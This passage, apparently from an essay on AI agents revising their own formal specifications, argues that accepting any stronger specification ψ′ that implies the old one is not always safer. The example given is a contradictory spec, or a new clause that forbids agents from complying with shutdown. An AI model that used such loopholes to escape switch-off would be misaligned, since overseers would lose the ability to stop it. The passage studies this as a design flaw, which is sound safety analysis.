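
$$\psi'\Rightarrow\psi$$

Anything that satisfies ψ′ then also satisfies ψ, so by induction the agents can never permit themselves to do anything the people hadn't already allowed. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) found that software specifications go out of date sooner if they include more detail about how the program works, so the top-level specification should contain as little of that detail as possible, which may also reduce the number of amendments.

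But "tighter" in logic doesn't always mean safer. The checker would accept a self-contradictory ψ′, which no system could satisfy. It would also accept a new clause requiring the agents to deliver every order within a day, because any system that obeys both the old clauses and the new one still obeys the old ones. If the old specification allowed people to switch the agents off but didn't require the agents to comply, the new clause could forbid them to comply, since an agent that is off can't deliver anything. The first specification would have to require that people can switch the agents off and repeal later clauses, before anybody knew which later clauses would conflict with those requirements.
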